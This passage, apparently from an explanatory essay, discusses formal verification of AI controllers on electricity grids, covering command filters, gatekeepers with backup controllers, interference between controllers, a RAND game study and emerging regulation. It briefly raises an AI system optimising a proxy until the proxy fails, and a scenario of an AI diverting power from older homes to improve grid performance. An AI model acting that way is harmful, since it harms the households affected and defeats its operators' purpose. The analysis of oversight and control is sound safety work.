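The state of a grid is much easier to describe than that of a human body. The energy balance of the rotors determines the average frequency, so engineers don't have to track every electron, and a proof can start from a range of states instead of exact measurements. The difficult unknowns are human-made, such as relay settings, sealed inverter software and the habits of plant owners. Unlike the state of a body, these can be written down, disclosed and tested, but in Spain that hadn't happened reliably enough.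 Incomplete knowledge of the grid is therefore partly a problem of obligations and inspection, which better mathematics alone won't solve.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, since the developer must now convince him that the world model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong. On a grid, threat modelling and proof depend on each other. Threat modelling identifies the disturbance class that the proof must cover, such as a lightning strike that disconnects a wind farm and a gas plant together. The proof then shows whether the reserves are enough for everything in that class.

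The hardest harms may also be impossible to specify precisely. Dickson asks how a developer could define misinformation when a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. In a comment published with his essay, a reader objects that he attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes, since the proposal's examples include narrow properties, such as a DNA synthesiser being unable to make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that a substitute measure can fail once an AI system optimises for it. They suggest using several specifications, or cautious ones that forbid more than necessary.

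Frequency limits avoid most of this difficulty because they are numbers, but they don't cover everything people want from a grid. RAND, the American research organisation, warns in a public account of its work on AI in electricity that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved grid performance. The frequency could stay within its band while this happened. An operator can add a limit on how often any district loses supply, just as the British standard limits the demand lost in one event. Such limits are easy to write once somebody notices they are missing.

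A guarantee can fall between certainty and a rough estimate, although both sides sometimes argue as if those were the only choices. Dickson says that estimating failure rates would be a much more reasonable goal. The co-author answers that a proved upper limit on a probability is a middle option. Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a precedent, saying that about 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. The example supports modelling, but it also supports Dickson's position, because structural engineers calculate tolerances and don't prove that a bridge will stand. A grid guarantee with a tested error margin would be closer to that practice than to a theorem about software.

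For short time horizons, the co-author suggests proving only that a simple backup controller could still take over. After a 1 GW loss, the battery in the earlier example, with its ramp limit of 0.5 GW per second, must start before the frequency falls below 49.71 Hz. A gatekeeper that checks two 0.1-second updates ahead can let the AI leave the battery idle only while the frequency is above 49.75 Hz. A command to charge the battery would need a larger margin. The gatekeeper doesn't have to forecast the AI's behaviour far ahead, but the backup controller still needs its own proof.

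The case that AI will make proofs easier to produce has grown stronger. Dickson expected advances in AI to come too late to help, but ARIA dropped a whole technical area because they came early. Ammann describes how AI might help with control. Training software searches for a neural certificate, a learned function similar to a Lyapunov function, and a small trusted program checks it. The operator then has to trust only the checker and the assumptions. But faster search doesn't reveal a wrong relay setting, so as proofs get easier, the assumptions account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

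### Several controllers on one grid

A proof for one filter usually treats the rest of the grid as a fixed model plus disturbances. If the grid contains other filters, two controllers that are each safe alone can interfere with each other.

Suppose the example grid has lost 1 GW, the frequency is 49.7 Hz and a = 0.5, so the barrier condition requires 0.52 GW. Two companies each own an idle battery whose AI controller commands zero. Each battery's filter calculates the shortfall from RoCoF, using the correct inertia, as if no other filter existed. Each therefore supplies 0.52 GW, for a total of 1.04 GW. At the next update the frequency is rising slightly, so each filter calculates that its battery is no longer needed and returns it to zero. If the updates are fast enough that the frequency barely changes between them, the total keeps jumping between 0 and 1.04 GW. Either filter alone would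 have reached 0.52 GW in one update and stayed close to the required power.

The earlier formula for a wrong inertia value explains this. With n identical filters, each update multiplies the error in their total power by

1 − n × M′/M

where M is the grid's true inertia coefficient and M′ the value each filter uses. For two filters with the right value, the factor is −1, so the error changes sign and never shrinks. To converge, the filters need n × M′ to be less than 2M. Ten filters that each use the correct inertia miss this condition by a factor of five.

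The filters can avoid the problem if each makes only a share of the correction. The sum of their gains must stay below a limit, where a filter's gain is the power it adds for each hertz per second of error. In the example the limit is 2M, or 9.6 GW per hertz per second, so ten filters can have just under 0.96 each. The limit halves if the RoCoF readings are one update old, and halves again if H falls from 4 to 2 seconds. So as inverters replace turbines, the number of fast controllers grows while the limit on their total gain falls. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's convergence condition covers the gains and inertias of the whole grid for the same reason, so no supplier can check it for one product alone.

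Gates for switching commands can conflict too. In the switching example, three lines serve the 600 MW plant. Suppose two control centres each propose to open a different one. Each command passes its own N-1 check, but if both centres act at once, only one line remains. A shared queue that admits one switching command at a time would prevent this if each gate repeats its check after the previous command takes effect.

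Dalrymple and colleagues recommend compositional proofs, which divide the problem into parts with contracts between them. A separate proof shows that each part meets its contract, assuming the others meet theirs. For example, a battery owner could agree never to change output by more than 0.1 GW between updates. A neighbouring filter would treat a change of that size as an error in its estimate of the shortfall, which reduces the margin by 0.042 Hz with a = 0.5. With ten such neighbours, the worst-case reduction is 0.42 Hz, most of the 0.5 Hz between nominal frequency and the limit. Large numbers of devices like those in SAGEflex would therefore need tight limits, which restrict what the devices can offer.

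RAND has studied a different kind of interaction. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts a game in which generator operators choose how much power to produce and load aggregators choose how much to consume. Each player's payoff falls when total supply and demand don't match. At every step, the program picks one player at random, who usually but not always takes the best available action.

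The "AI-enabled" players differed from ordinary players in only one way at a time. In the most important case, they could choose any action, while ordinary players could choose only actions close to their current one. The team tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-enabled players of each type, and six of only one type, running each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. With few AI-enabled players, total welfare rose steadily towards its maximum near zero. As their number increased, welfare rose faster, but more runs then fell to a poor equilibrium at about −4.5 million. In the team's replication of the original game, no run that reached this equilibrium recovered.

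Tapia and colleagues attribute the falls to occasional bad choices. A player who can choose any option can make a very large mistake that the next player may be unable to offset. Ordinary players make only small mistakes, so they act as a buffer. When the team restricted the AI-enabled players to small moves too, the falls stopped, but welfare settled at about −970,000, compared with an average of about −15,000 in the best settings. Three other supposed advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communication and a stronger preference for the best option) caused no such decline.

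In its public account, RAND says that the researchers "ran thousands of simulations of a working power grid". The working paper describes a game that doesn't model frequency, line failures or cascades, and the settings it lists come to about 1,500 runs. RAND also says publicly that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but in the paper those operators steady the system. The paper hasn't been through formal peer review, and the team couldn't fully reproduce the original game's results. The text is also inconsistent about whether the stable case had three or six AI-enabled players of each type, so operators can't use it to determine how many are too many.

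The mechanism carries over to real grids, where large, independent moves are harder for others to correct than small ones, whether a person or an AI system makes them. Tapia and colleagues recommend limiting the range of actions open to AI, keeping it to less critical positions, or adding human oversight. A limit on the size of each command is the easiest of these to enforce in a filter, but a grid that has just lost a power plant may need a large move quickly.

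### The evidence that industry and regulators ask for

In the United States, EPRI launched the SAFERai.power initiative in 2026 to help utilities judge whether an AI system is ready for operational use. According to the trade magazine T&D World, it will produce a risk framework, evidence templates and an open-source assessment toolkit. The framework will cover how AI can fail, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and will sort uses into tiers. Both the technology provider and the utility will document the risks. The founding members include large utilities, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and suppliers such as Microsoft and NVIDIA.

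T&D World mentions no requirement for a formal proof, and a supplier's participation is voluntary. A proof could still be part of the evidence for the highest tier. Requiring documents from both sides suits grid control well, because the supplier knows how the filter works and the utility knows its relays, reserves and other controllers.

NERC, which can make its reliability standards binding in the United States, is also a founding member. Its president, Jim Robb, said that understanding both the benefits and the risks of AI will be critical, but his statement doesn't make the work compulsory. The standards on models of inverter-based plants that the federal regulator ordered in 2023 don't concern AI, but they may matter more for a future proof because they should improve the data that any proof about a grid controller depends on.

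The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is intended to be a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. A system that only forecasts demand may not qualify, while one whose malfunction could endanger people is more likely to. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the design, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. For these safety components, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. After a postponement in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

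The Act doesn't require a formal proof either. It accepts documented risk management and test results, which a developer can produce for systems far too large to verify. But a test threshold is meaningful only if the developer counts independent trials honestly. Human oversight also does little for a controller that acts within a tenth of a second, because a person can switch it off or limit its role in advance but can't approve each command. For these fast controllers, a formally verified command filter with a monitor and a backup would fill a gap in the general requirements.

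RAND suggests that regulators create sandboxes where companies can test AI before using it on the grid, and require power companies to report every use of AI. New York's order for an inventory is a step toward such reporting. For fast controllers, an inventory would be more useful if it also recorded each controller's gain and the measurements it relies on, because an operator needs the total gain to know whether adding another filter is safe.

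A supplier's proof must also match the equipment on site. Ammann notes that a party who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. For a battery filter, the operator could ask for the software version, the values of a and the inertia constant, the largest loss covered, and the power and ramp rate the proof assumes. A commissioning test can check the battery's power and ramp rate directly. If the proof assumes 0.5 GW per second and the battery reaches only 0.4, it needs 2.5 seconds to replace a lost gigawatt instead of 2. If nothing else responds, the battery must start while the frequency is still above 49.76 Hz instead of 49.71 Hz, so a certificate for the faster battery no longer applies.
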